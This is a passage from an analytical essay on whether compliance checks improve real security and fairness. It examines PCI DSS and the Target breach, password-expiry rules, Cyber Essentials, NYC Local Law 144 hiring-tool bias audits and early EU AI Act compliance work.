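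*A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), a report by Senate Commerce Committee staff, reconstructs the attack mostly from press reports and expert analyses. The attackers apparently stole a password from a heating and refrigeration contractor that used Target's billing system. From there they reached the payment network and installed malware on the tills. Target's security software reportedly raised urgent alerts on 30 November, before the attackers began moving data out on 2 December, but the security team did not act on them. Target learned of the theft from the Justice Department on 12 December.

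The assessment could not have covered what happened in November, and the scope of the standard was also a problem. PCI DSS required both a password and a second proof of identity for remote access to payment networks. The staff noted that the contractor's billing system was not technically part of Target's payment network, so Target could meet the requirement without requiring a second proof of identity for access to that system.

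Target had also bought detection software that worked, so an auditor who asked for evidence of the control would have found plenty. But Mulligan said the company logged more than a billion events a day, which its tools narrowed to a few hundred for staff to review. The staff report suggests that the team may have dismissed real alerts as false because alarms were so frequent.

### Were breached companies really compliant?

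Digital Transactions, a payments trade publication, described a growing list of retailers and payment processors that, like Target, had reported a breach less than a year after passing an inspection.

The card industry replies that these companies had stopped complying by the time criminals broke in. Ellen Richey of Visa told the senators that Visa had yet to see a breach at a company that was fully compliant at the time. Target may well have been out of compliance when it was breached. One theory is that the attackers used a default account in management software, and PCI DSS requires companies to remove or change such accounts.

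Still, Visa's claim is weak evidence that compliance prevents breaches. Suppose a company must meet 300 requirements, and each has an independent 99% chance of being met on a given day. The chance that all 300 are met is 0.99^300, or about 5%. An investigator would find a lapse at about 95% of companies, including those that nobody had attacked. The 99% is invented, but the example shows why we also need to know how often companies that weren't breached have lapses.

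Verizon, which sells card-security assessments, reported in 2015 that none of the breached companies it had investigated over ten years had been fully compliant when they were breached. But among companies that had passed an assessment, only 28.6% were still fully compliant when Verizon checked them less than a year later. Lapses were therefore more common among breached companies, but they were common in both groups. Investigators probably also search harder after a theft, which would exaggerate the difference.

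The reply also gives customers little reassurance, because a shop's bank sees only that the shop passed its last assessment. If most companies lapse within a year, a valid certificate is a poor guide to whether a company still complies.

### An online shop built to fail

Rahaman and colleagues tested the scanners by building an online shop with 35 deliberate flaws. Six concerned how the shop stored data, which a scanner can't see from outside. The rules required a shop to fix 26 of the other 29 before it could pass. The researchers ordered scans from six vendors, fixed only what each vendor demanded, and repeated the scan until the shop passed.

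| Price of the service | On the council's approved list | Flaws found (of 29) | Flaws left when the shop passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,995 a year | Yes | 17 | 18 |
| $2,190 a year | Yes | 21 | 7 |
| $495 a year | Yes | 17 | 18 |
| $250 a year | Yes | 16 | 15 |
| $67 a month | No | 7 | 25 |
| $59 a quarter | No | 16 | 20 |

The $495 vendor used the $2,995 vendor's scanning system, which explains their identical results.

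All six vendors passed a shop that still sent sensitive information, such as login details, without encryption. None found the flaw in the shop's login pages that lets an attacker send commands to the database. Some flaws are hard to detect from outside, and the vendors did try, sending between about 24,000 and 147,000 requests to the shop in each scan.

All six scanners detected that the shop's database was open to the internet, which should have meant automatic failure, but only two vendors demanded a fix. The others listed the problem as minor and passed the shop, which technical difficulty can't excuse because their scanners had detected it.

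One vendor's scanner also wrongly flagged the shop's currency-switching feature as a database flaw, so the researchers had to rewrite harmless code to pass.

They then ran gentler tests on 1,203 real websites that took card payments. Of these, 86% had at least one flaw that should have kept them from passing. The most common, on 63% of the sites, was a failure to check whether anyone had tampered with code loaded from another company. More seriously, 14% of the sites could send sensitive information without encryption, and 5% left a database port open to the internet. None used the default database password that the researchers tested for.

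The researchers assumed that these websites had passed their scans, since banks require it, but could not confirm this. Some shops may have sent their banks inadequate reports or none, in which case the failure was the banks' rather than the scanners'.

### Flaws that survive perfect compliance

Better scanners would help only with flaws that the standard covers. *Compliance Cautions* (Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues, 2020) examined what could still go wrong if an organisation followed every rule exactly. Six researchers read three American standards line by line: PCI DSS, one that protects federal tax information, and one that covers the computer systems that run the electricity grid. They identified 148 problems and asked four experienced practitioners to judge 49 of them.

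| Standard | Controls | Problems identified | Confirmed by experts | Plausible | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax information | 309 | 81 | 17 | 1 | 2 |
| PCI DSS | 851 | 46 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Electricity grid | 79 | 21 | 1 | 7 | 1 |

"Confirmed" means an expert had seen the problem or its consequences in practice. The sample favoured serious problems, so the proportions may not hold for all 148. The researchers also read each document on its own, and the expert on the grid standard, who had helped write the series it belongs to, thought related documents made many of the problems less likely.

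Some problems were omissions. PCI DSS required companies to correct flaws found in a simulated attack but did not specify a deadline or who should do the work. The tax standard did not require technicians to check a backup for malware before restoring it after an attack, so they could restore the malware along with the data.

The tax standard also contained a poor proxy. An agency had to check every third old storage device to confirm that it had destroyed them properly. This gave a small memory stick the same weight as a disk holding millions of tax records, so an agency could check the required number of devices and still miss most of the data.

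Other rules discouraged good practice. Two items in PCI DSS added extra audit checks only for companies that used certain optional controls, so a company could avoid the risk of failing those checks by not using the controls. The grid expert described a similar effect from fines. A power company that looked for weaknesses beyond the required minimum might find some, report them and pay a penalty for them.

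Good organisations do more than a standard requires. At New York City's cyber defence agency, a board already reviewed every request to install software, which dealt with one of the problems in the tax standard. But all four experts had seen auditors use the standards as line-by-line checklists. Preparing for one tax audit occupied the city's compliance team and several technicians for about four months, time they could not spend on risks the standard did not cover.

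Fixing the list was also difficult. The researchers tried nine times to report the problems to the tax authority and received only automated replies. The card industry's working group was more receptive, and told them that the next version of its standard would extend protections beyond the part of the network that holds card data. But the version published in 2022 still lets companies narrow an assessment by isolating their card systems.

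### Why did offices change passwords every 90 days?

According to Stevens and colleagues, one rule in the tax standard did more harm than good. It required staff to change their passwords regularly, which encourages people to write the new ones down beside their computers. Without the standard, an agency might have chosen a better password policy.

The rule once had a mathematical justification. In 1985, the US Department of Defense published a guideline on managing passwords with a formula for the chance that an attacker guesses one before it expires:

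P = L × R ÷ S

Here L is the password's lifetime, R is the number of guesses an attacker can make in a given time, and S is the number of possible passwords. Eight random lower-case letters have about 209 billion combinations. If a login screen allows ten guesses a minute, an attacker has about a 1 in 40,000 chance of guessing the password in a year. Changing the password every 90 days reduces that to about 1 in 160,000.

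The formula stops helping when an attacker steals a file of scrambled passwords and guesses on their own computer. At ten billion guesses a second, a password of eight lower-case letters lasts at most 21 seconds, so a 90-day limit hardly matters. The formula also assumes that every password is random and unrelated to the last one, but people who must change passwords four times a year tend to make small changes, such as "Summer1" to "Summer2".

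Yinqian Zhang, Fabian Monrose and Michael Reiter measured this habit in 2010 using old passwords from thousands of university accounts. If they knew a person's previous password, they could guess the next one within five attempts for 17% of accounts. With a stolen file of scrambled passwords, they could work out 41% of the new ones in about three seconds each. Forced changes still lock out some intruders who hold an old password, but Sonia Chiasson and Paul van Oorschot calculated in 2015 that the benefit was minor at best.

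In June 2017, NIST reversed its advice and told organisations not to require regular password changes, but to require a change when there was evidence that somebody had obtained the password. Microsoft dropped password expiry from its recommended Windows settings in 2019, calling it "an ancient and obsolete mitigation of very low value". In its 2025 revision, NIST went from advising against required regular changes to prohibiting organisations that follow the guideline from requiring them.

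Checklists changed more slowly. PCI DSS required password changes every 90 days until March 2024, almost seven years after NIST's reversal. The current version keeps the rule where a password is the only proof of identity, unless the company continuously analyses the security of its accounts. The outdated rule probably lasted partly because it was easy to audit. An assessor could look at one setting, whereas NIST's alternative requires a company to notice when somebody has stolen a password.

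### Do the controls themselves work?

Some checklists kept the old rule that passwords must be changed regularly, but Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme launched in 2014, tells organisations not to enforce it. The scheme covers five kinds of control: firewalls, secure settings, software updates, limits on user access and protection against malicious software. For the basic certificate, a company answers a questionnaire and an assessor reviews the answers. For Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests the systems.

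In 2015, researchers at Lancaster University examined how well the controls protected the networks of four small and medium-sized organisations against 200 flaws that attackers could exploit over the internet with widely available tools. The controls at least partly blocked more than 99% of the flaws, which is good evidence that the list contains the right items for common attacks. Like Stevens's team, though, the researchers assumed that organisations had put the controls in place. The scheme also does not claim to stop a skilled attacker with a specific target.

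Insurance data reflect actual losses. The British government reports that organisations with the controls make 92% fewer cyber insurance claims than those without. Some of that difference may arise because careful companies are more likely both to get a certificate and to avoid attacks for other reasons.

A hypothetical example shows how much this could matter. Suppose careful companies have a 2% chance of making an insurance claim each year, careless ones have a 10% chance, and certification has no effect on either. If 90% of certified companies and 20% of uncertified ones are careful, the average claim rate is 2.8% for certified companies and 8.4% for the rest. Certified companies would make 67% fewer claims solely because more of them are careful.

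With these rates, selection alone could produce a gap of at most 80%, and only if every certified company were careful and every other company careless. To produce a 92% gap, careful and careless companies would have to differ more than these rates assume. The controls therefore probably account for some of the gap, though we can't tell how much from the insurance figure alone.

Making certification compulsory reduces this problem, because companies no longer choose whether to take part. The wealth manager St James's Place required its more than 2,800 partner businesses to get Cyber Essentials Plus, and reported that security incidents fell by about 80%. This is more persuasive than a comparison between volunteers and everyone else, but it is one company's own before-and-after figure, and other improvements made at the same time may have contributed.

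How fully a company adopts a control also matters. In a 2023 study, the insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared companies' questionnaire answers with their later cyber incidents. It found that multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, helped when companies used it for all remote access, administrator accounts and sensitive data. A company that protects only its email could truthfully answer yes to "Do you use multi-factor authentication?" and get little of the benefit.

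### The allegations against Delve

Preparing for an assessment takes so much work that start-ups now sell software to automate it. Delve, founded in 2023 and once valued at about $300 million, promised to use AI to help companies obtain SOC 2 reports and comply with privacy laws. In March 2026, an anonymous writer accused it of supplying near-identical audit reports and fabricating the evidence behind them. Analytics Drift repeated the writer's claim that 493 of 494 reports were almost the same.

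Delve disputed the accusations. It attributed the similarities to standard industry templates, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*, and said independent auditors, not Delve, issued the final reports.

Shared templates are a reasonable explanation for matching text, up to a point. SOC 2 reports use the same criteria and much of the same professional wording, so a high percentage of matching text proves little. Identical test results for companies with different systems would be far more troubling, as would evidence describing meetings and checks that never took place. An outsider would need the underlying records to determine whether either had occurred.

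Y Combinator, a start-up investor that had backed Delve, cut ties with the company. Y Combinator's chief executive, Garry Tan, said it had asked Delve to leave after a breakdown of trust, Hills reported in *$300M Startup Delve Dropped by Y Combinator After Compliance Scandal Claims*. Delve's operating chief, Selin Kocalar, confirmed that the two had "parted ways", according to Observatorio Global's *Embattled startup Delve has ‘parted ways’ with Y Combinator*, which summarises reporting by TechCrunch. Several customers said they were moving to rival services. These were business decisions, not findings by a court or regulator, and the allegations remained contested.

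Software that checks every day whether a company still encrypts its laptops gives better evidence than a screenshot taken once a year. But the same software could also produce a plausible policy, risk assessment or set of meeting minutes for a company that had done none of the work. A customer who receives the report may have no way to tell whether the company did the work.

### Who pays the assessor, and who reads the report?

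In both PCI DSS and SOC 2, the company being assessed normally chooses and pays the assessor, so a strict assessor may lose that customer to a lenient one. Rahaman and colleagues made this point about scanning vendors, and it may be one reason four of those vendors noticed an open database but still passed the shop.

The people who need an honest result have less influence. Cardholders suffer the inconvenience when a shop loses their data, but they never see its scan report. Banks receive the reports, but Rahaman and his colleagues estimated that banks and card companies would have to screen millions every quarter, and doubted that anyone was doing it well. A business customer may ask for a SOC 2 report mainly because its purchasing checklist includes one. If the customer files the report unread, the seller gains nothing by choosing a better auditor.

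Professional discipline limits the damage. Accounting firms that issue SOC 2 reports are reviewed by other accountants and can lose their reputations. The card industry's council tests scanning vendors before it approves them and keeps changing the test so that they can't learn the answers. It also told Rahaman's team that it warns or removes vendors after complaints. But a shop that has passed too easily has little reason to complain, so complaints are an unreliable safeguard.

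An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat showed that changing who pays assessors can make them more honest. Factories there had chosen and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013) randomly placed some factories under a new system that assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other inspectors to repeat some of the measurements. Auditors later received bonuses for accuracy too. They became about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

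The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from the central fund alone. A smokestack reading is also easier to repeat than a judgement about a company's security policies, although security scans are more like smokestack readings. The card industry's council could assign vendors to shops, pay them from a common fund and rescan a random sample. A vendor that had passed a shop with an open database would then risk getting caught.

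## Can bias be reduced to a ratio? New York City's hiring law

New York City regulates biased hiring software much as the card companies regulate shops, by making the company under inspection find its own inspector. New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) bars employers from using certain automated tools to screen job applicants or choose staff for promotion unless an independent auditor has examined the tool for bias within the past year. According to Wright and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024), no jurisdiction had previously required such audits of commercial systems.

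Employers must post a summary of the results on their websites. They must also tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The penalty is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) wrote the detailed rules and began enforcing the law in July 2023.

### From a worry about bias to a fraction

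The auditor compares how often the tool advances people from different groups, using a calculation in DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). A group's *selection rate* is the share of its members who move forward. Its *impact ratio* is that rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group.

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the software advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women:

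women's impact ratio = 40% ÷ 50% = 0.8

The auditor repeats this for each racial and ethnic group, and for combinations such as Black women or Asian men. Including combinations avoids the mistake Madaio and colleagues warned about in their fairness checklist.

The law sets no minimum ratio. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the official guidance from the city's DCWP, confirms that the law doesn't require employers to take any specific action after a bad result, although other laws against discrimination still apply. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144.

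Even a perfect impact ratio doesn't show whether the tool picks suitable people. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 30 of each are suitable. A tool that advances the 30 suitable men and 30 women chosen at random has an impact ratio of 1.0, although it rejects about 21 suitable women and no suitable men.

Tools that score applicants need a different calculation. The rule proposed in DCWP's *Notice of Public Hearing and Opportunity to Comment on Proposed Rules* (2022) would have compared each group's average score. Under the final rule, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median, the middle score in the whole sample. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues call this unrealistic in *Auditing the Audits* (2025) because employers set their own cut-offs. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the women's ratio is 1.0, and the employer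 would have to publish only that figure. But if the recruiter interviews only the top twenty and 16 of them are men, the women's ratio at that cut-off is 4% ÷ 16%, or 0.25.

### Why 0.8 is not the legal test

Employers often judge an impact ratio by the *four-fifths rule*. Under federal guidelines, enforcement agencies generally treated a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The women's selection rate in the first example just reaches that threshold.

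Gerchick and colleagues note that the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) itself called the figure "merely a rule of thumb". Wright and colleagues explain that a lower ratio suggests possible discrimination and calls for further investigation. In court, an employer can defend a practice on the grounds that the job requires it, and the worker can reply that another practice would have worked as well with less harm. A lifting test for warehouse staff might therefore be lawful with a ratio of 0.6, while a hiring tool with a ratio of 0.9 might be unlawful if the employer had no good reason for the gap.

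In *The Four-Fifths Rule Is Not Disparate Impact* (2022), Elizabeth Watkins, Michael McKenna and Jiahao Chen objected that AI researchers had treated one part of the law as the whole and built it into fairness software. An engineer who runs that software can get a passing result on a legal question that nobody has examined. Wachter and her colleagues had made a similar argument about European law.

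The rule also doesn't account for how many people applied. If 39 of the 100 women had advanced instead of 40, the ratio would be 0.78, but a tool that treated both sexes alike would produce a gap that large more than one time in ten. If an employer had 10,000 applicants of each sex and advanced 50% of the men and 45% of the women, the ratio would be 0.9, well above the line. Chance would almost never produce this gap, and 500 more women would have advanced at the men's rate.

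### Which tools and people the rules cover

Local Law 144 applies to software that is used to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. DCWP's rules limit that phrase to cases where the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way, such as a recruiter's. CIO Dive reported that DCWP proposed rules in September 2022, revised them that December and changed them again after a second public hearing in January. The first proposal also covered outputs that "modify" a conclusion reached another way, but the final rule does not.

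An employer's choice of how to weight the software's score can determine whether it needs an audit. Suppose two companies buy the same applicant-ranking software. The first gives the score a weight of 40% and two other criteria 30% each, so it needs an audit. The second gives the score 30% and the other criteria 35% each, so it probably doesn't, even if the software disadvantages women just as much there. A lawyer could free the first company from the audit requirement by changing these weights, without any change to the software's code.

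Under DCWP's guidance, the law also doesn't cover software that searches a bank of résumés or invites people to apply, because those people have not yet applied for a specific position. A tool could pass over most women at that stage and then fairly assess the few who applied, and the audit would count only the women who applied.

The final rules are broader than an earlier draft in one respect. The draft applied only to techniques whose developers had refined them through cross-validation or with training and testing data. Mondaq's *NYC issues final regulations on automated employment decision tools law* explains that DCWP dropped this condition.

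The required calculations cover sex, race and ethnicity but omit age, disability and pregnancy, even though employers have long discriminated on those grounds too. Gerchick and colleagues cite research by Groves and colleagues that attributes both this omission and the law's definition of which tools it covers partly to industry lobbying.

The auditor may also leave out the impact ratio for any group, including a racial group, that makes up less than 2% of the data. DCWP's first proposal, which had no such exception, included a worked example with 2,571 applicants in 14 groups. The only ratio below 0.8 was for non-Hispanic Native American women, of whom the tool had advanced 7 out of 17. Those 17 women are 0.7% of the applicants, so under the final rule an auditor could omit the ratio most likely to raise questions.

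The exception has a good statistical reason. If the tool had advanced one more of these women, their ratio would have risen from 0.79 to 0.90, so the low figure is weak evidence of bias. But a group that is small at every employer may go unexamined everywhere. Combining several years of applications would often give a large enough sample to report.

### What the published audits contained

The city keeps no public register of audits, so Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching employers' and auditors' websites. Some of the researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which campaigns against discrimination. The team found 44 reports, published between July 2023 and early November 2024, containing 116 audits, each covering one tool and one kind of job. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue.

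| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
| Audits with at least one impact ratio below 0.8 | 53% of audits |
| Audits missing the race or sex of some applicants | 83% of audits |
| Ratios that could be below 0.8 if everyone with missing data belonged to the group in question | 70% of ratios |
| Ratios that could be below 0.8 if people with missing data resembled the other applicants | 28% of ratios |

The last two rows cover only audits that disclosed how many people had missing data. The first example shows how these rows work if it also includes 20 applicants of unknown sex. If all 20 are women and none advanced, the women's selection rate is 40 out of 120, or 33%, and their ratio is 0.67. If all 20 are women who advanced, the rate is 60 out of 120 and the ratio is 1.0. The published ratio of 0.8 is therefore compatible with a large gap or no gap.

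Gerchick and colleagues accept that the people with missing data are unlikely to all belong to one group. Their milder assumption is that half of the 20 are women, as in the known sample. The women's ratio could then range from 0.73, if none of those ten advanced, to 0.91, if all did. The 28% probably deserves more weight than the 70%, but even 28% is a lot of uncertainty for a figure that employers report to three decimal places.

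Applicants may prefer not to state their race or sex, so missing data does not necessarily mean that anyone is hiding something. DCWP bars auditors from using software to guess these details, which keeps wrong guesses out of the data but leaves the gaps. In several audits, the people with missing data far outnumbered the rest.

The low ratios behind the 53% all came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, rather than from comparing men with women. Gerchick and colleagues found that 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio included a non-White group selected at less than four-fifths of the White group's rate. The other sets showed no clear pattern. Some low ratios may also be due to chance, since an audit that reports twenty or more ratios has many opportunities to produce a low one.

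If an employer had too few records, the rules allowed the auditor to use test data. About 16% of the reports did so. In at least one case, the auditor generated the applicants' scores at random, so the scores did not depend on the applicants' group or on the hiring tool. Another set of test data produced the same selection rate for every group. DCWP had set no requirements for test data, to leave room for good practice to develop, so an auditor who used random numbers and disclosed it might have satisfied the rules.

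Real data could also be uninformative, because several employers may pool their records. Gerchick and colleagues thought that audits posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington probably shared results from the same analyses of tools made by HireVue, a hiring-software company. The rules permit this if each employer contributed data or is using the tool for the first time. But a pooled audit may mainly show a JetBlue applicant how the tool treated applicants to other employers, with different jobs and cut-offs.

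Even calculating the ratio, which looks like simple arithmetic, required interpretation. The most selected group should have a ratio of exactly 1.0 and every other group a lower one, yet 54% of the audits contained a ratio above 1. This was generally because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison, for instance when the most selected group was very small.

Some companies nevertheless made broad claims about their results. One vendor announced that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", but the public version of the audit did not give the number of applicants in each group.

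### Why a missing audit proves no violation

Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices, as a job seeker would. The students found audits for 18 employers and notices for 13.

Researchers can count the employers that publicly comply with the law, but they can't calculate how many break it. The students found no posted audit for about 95% of the employers. An employer without one might not use such software, or might have decided that its software falls outside the definition. It might be waiting for an auditor, or have put the audit on a page the students missed. It might also have commissioned an audit, disliked the results and kept them private. An outsider can't tell these cases apart, and Wright and colleagues call the resulting uncertainty *null compliance*.

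Employers may also have financial reasons not to publish. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine for a year of non-compliance at $547,500, or $1,500 a day, and note that a discrimination lawsuit can cost much more. A rejected applicant's lawyer could use a published ratio of 0.6 as a starting point for such a lawsuit. Employers with the worst results therefore have the most reason not to publish, so the public audits may make hiring software look fairer than it is.

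Gerchick and colleagues report that 96% of the 386 ratios in Wright's sample were above 0.8. This can be consistent with their own finding that 53% of audits contained a ratio below 0.8, because an audit can contain many ratios. If each ratio had an independent 4% chance of being low, an audit with 20 ratios would have a 56% chance of containing at least one low ratio (1 − 0.96^20). A company that advertises the 96% and a campaigner who cites the 53% could therefore both be honest.

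### One problem or seventeen?

DCWP relied mainly on complaints to find violations. Its guidance asks complainants for the tool's name and type, which an applicant is unlikely to know if the employer never disclosed using one. Vilda Vera Mayuga, then the commissioner, told the City Council in June 2025 that few complaints had arrived, that her agency was not expert in AI or discrimination, and that it had received no new resources for the law (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). She described the agency's method as "education-first".

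The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined DCWP's first two years of enforcement and published the results in December 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's 311 helpline never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells these bias audits and so stands to gain from stricter enforcement.

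DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations concerning audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and the public posting of results.

The disagreement between assessors more likely reflects a lack of effort by DCWP than a rule too vague to apply consistently, because DCWP had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The 17 findings are still potential violations, since nobody has ruled on them. The 32 companies came from lists that Cornell University and the ACLU had compiled of employers with published audits. Nobody had checked the employers that had published nothing, and the most serious violations may be among them.

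Timko and Schmidt report that DCWP saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and said it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to check that employers renew their audits each year and to ask for demonstrations of the tools. But it declined to investigate why there were so few complaints, set up a way to find violations without relying on complaints, or fully investigate the 17 potential violations. It therefore had little basis for deciding whether non-compliance was widespread.

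Wright and colleagues had thought the law gave DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller concluded that DCWP had this power but rarely used it.

The agency has become more aggressive since Sam Levine, a former federal consumer-protection official, took over in January 2026. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) describes early cases against delivery apps and employment agencies, but none under Local Law 144. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported that Levine's AI strategy emphasised enforcing existing laws. In November, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) named algorithmic decision-making as one of the agency's priorities, noted its larger budget and staff, and advised companies to list their automated hiring tools.

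The rules had not changed by late July 2026, when DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* still showed the version in force since 2023. The New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how algorithmic and automated employment decision tools affect employees.

### The case for repairing the law

Local Law 144 produced the first public data of its kind. Without it, Gerchick and colleagues would not have had the 116 audits they criticise, and nobody outside the companies would know how much demographic data was missing. The team has combined the audit results in an open dataset, so other researchers can check its work and add later audits.

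Critics also need to compare the software with the recruiters it replaces. In the public consultation on the rules, one commenter argued that a recruiter may glance at a CV for ten seconds, reject it on instinct and leave no record of the reason. No law makes employers publish impact ratios for their recruiters. A tool with a ratio of 0.75 might be fairer than they were, but an audit of the tool alone can't show whether it is. An employer could find out by calculating the same ratio for its recruiters' earlier decisions.

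The lack of a pass mark can also be defended. If the law required 0.8, employers would have a strong incentive to stop once they reached it, even where they could easily close the rest of the gap. They might also choose the data or the version of the model that gave the best result, which researchers call *discrimination-hacking*. Publishing the figures without a pass mark leaves open whether they are acceptable, much as Laux and his co-authors recommended for European standards, but somebody then has to decide. DCWP refers discrimination claims to the city's Commission on Human Rights. The EEOC, which can also pursue them, would not normally see the audits unless someone complained.

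Gerchick and colleagues made ten recommendations for future laws. The table groups the main ones by the failure they address, and the last column gives the problem each would leave unsolved.

| Failure | Repair | What would remain difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Metric: the ratio can hide missing data and the employer's real cut-off | Publish the range of possible ratios, and compare groups across the whole range of scores | Deciding how large a gap is acceptable |
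| Scope: the audits leave out many groups | Include age, disability, pregnancy and more combinations | Persuading applicants to disclose this information |
| Enforcement: nobody can easily find, compare or check the audits | Require employers to file each audit with the agency before using the tool, and keep old audits public | Paying for staff who can recognise a bad audit |

Some of these repairs take little work, because an employer already knows how many applicants of unknown sex its software advanced. If 9 of the 20 in the earlier example had advanced, the auditor could assume all 20 were women and report a ratio of 0.82 for women, instead of a range from 0.67 to 1.0.

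A filing requirement would not reach employers that claim the law doesn't cover their software. The city could require those employers to register too and to state how much weight they give the software's output. An inspector could then check a few hiring decisions to see whether the recruiter had really given more weight to something else.

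## Does AI Act work change the system or only its paperwork?

Researchers could study New York's hiring law in operation, but the AI Act's high-risk duties don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Studies of those duties can therefore only show how companies are preparing. So far, companies have produced far more documents than changes to their systems, and the clearest change was one the engineers already wanted to make.

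### Fourteen requirements at a start-up

*Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026) traces the whole process of turning legal text into tickets at a start-up that makes AI tools for industrial workplaces. Simon Jarvers was also the company's AI governance officer, so he was partly studying his own work. None of the company's products was high-risk, but its managers wanted to be ready in case a future one was.

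The researchers condensed the provisions most relevant to developers, mainly Articles 9 to 15, into 14 requirements. In November 2025, eight of Jarvers's colleagues spent 90 minutes on them. Working in three groups, they listed what the company already did about each requirement and suggested what it could do next. Then everyone placed the suggestions on a chart of effort against impact, discussing each one until they agreed. Jarvers and the chief technology officer turned the results into a 12-month plan, with tickets in the company's ordinary project tracker.

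The staff thought that telling users they were dealing with AI, designing for human oversight and writing instructions would have a high impact for little effort. They rated logging and performance testing as valuable but laborious. Their ratings put technical documentation, data governance and formal risk management in the chart's "Money Pit" corner, for high-effort work that achieves little.

The researchers then followed three of the tickets for eight weeks.

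| Duty | Time spent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Logging (Article 12) | About 32 hours | A new tool that records what the AI does at each step |
| Telling users they are dealing with AI (Article 50) | About 2 hours | No change to the product, and a file explaining why its existing labels were enough |
| Technical documentation (Article 11) | About 8 hours | Diagrams of the software's architecture |

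The logging tool did change the system. When a customer reports an error, engineers can now trace what happened instead of relying on the customer's description. But the team had already wanted such a tool for debugging, so the Act may only have led them to build it sooner. The Act also requires some high-risk systems to record which person checked a result, while the tool identifies only the customer organisation that used the system. Identifying the person would mean changing how users log in, and might conflict with their privacy.

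The plan listed a first action for each of the 14 requirements, and eight of these were to write or update a document or diagram. For human oversight, the first action was to document the existing design with screenshots and workflow diagrams, much as the hiring company did with its override button. The plan left warnings about automation bias for later. Documenting an existing feature is reasonable if the feature already meets the duty, as the labels apparently did, but screenshots can't establish that the human oversight design meets its duty.

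### Who benefits from a duty?

Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos explain that staff rated duties highly when they expected them to help users or developers, and poorly when the duties seemed to help only auditors and regulators. The researchers expect engineers to comply only superficially with the low-rated duties, because people who experience compliance as box-ticking will approach it that way.

The study gives stronger evidence of the attitude than of the superficial work. When asked about benefits beyond compliance, developers called the value of the technical documentation "negligible". But Jarvers interviewed three of them to get the diagrams right.

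The ratings also reflect the interests of the people who gave them. Article 9's risk management is supposed to protect outsiders, such as job applicants who neither build nor buy the software. The developers felt they already managed risks by testing code and fixing bugs, but this work is more likely to reveal a crash than an unfair rejection. A low rating may therefore predict how engineers will treat a duty, but it doesn't measure the duty's value.

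Data governance scored badly for a different reason. The start-up uses other companies' models and doesn't train its own, so the team struggled to work out what Article 10 required of it. One participant complained that the requirements "could mean everything and nothing". These employees were trying to comply, so their confusion supports the conceptual objection. Clearer guidance might still solve part of the problem. The Act promises small firms a simplified form for technical documentation, but the European Commission had not published it, so the company risked having to do the work twice.

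The evidence comes from one small firm that already had an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and a governance officer. Its staff answered questions from a colleague whose job was to promote this work, although an outside researcher helped run the workshop. Some participants said afterwards that they saw more overlap between following the rules and improving the product, but seven of the eight still agreed that governance requirements compete with product improvements for time and resources. For example, when work on the logging ticket ran into a technical problem on the first day, the chief technology officer allowed only one more day because a customer delivery was due.

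### Why online checkers stop at the risk category

A firm without a governance officer may start with a free online compliance checker. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 of them, including one from the European Commission. Eight are questionnaires that end with a report on the system's risk category and the resulting duties. Two are chatbots, and two analyse technical material such as test results. One of the questionnaires had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026.

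| Part of the Act | Checkers that cover it (of 12) |
|---|---|
| Prohibited uses (Article 5) | 10 |
| High-risk classification (Article 6) | 10 |
| Risk management, data, documentation, information for deployers, human oversight (Articles 9, 10, 11, 13 and 14) | 5 for each article |
| Logs (Article 12) | 4 |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | 4 |

Classification is easier to automate because it depends mostly on facts the user already knows. The hiring company can say at once whether its software ranks job applicants, and the answer largely determines the category. The Act's classification rules also branch much like a questionnaire.

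A short questionnaire can't settle whether the company's data are "sufficiently representative", because that depends on who applies to its customers. The company's answer would only be its opinion. The evidence of compliance with Articles 9 to 15 is in datasets, logs, test results and working practices, which no one can inspect through a questionnaire.

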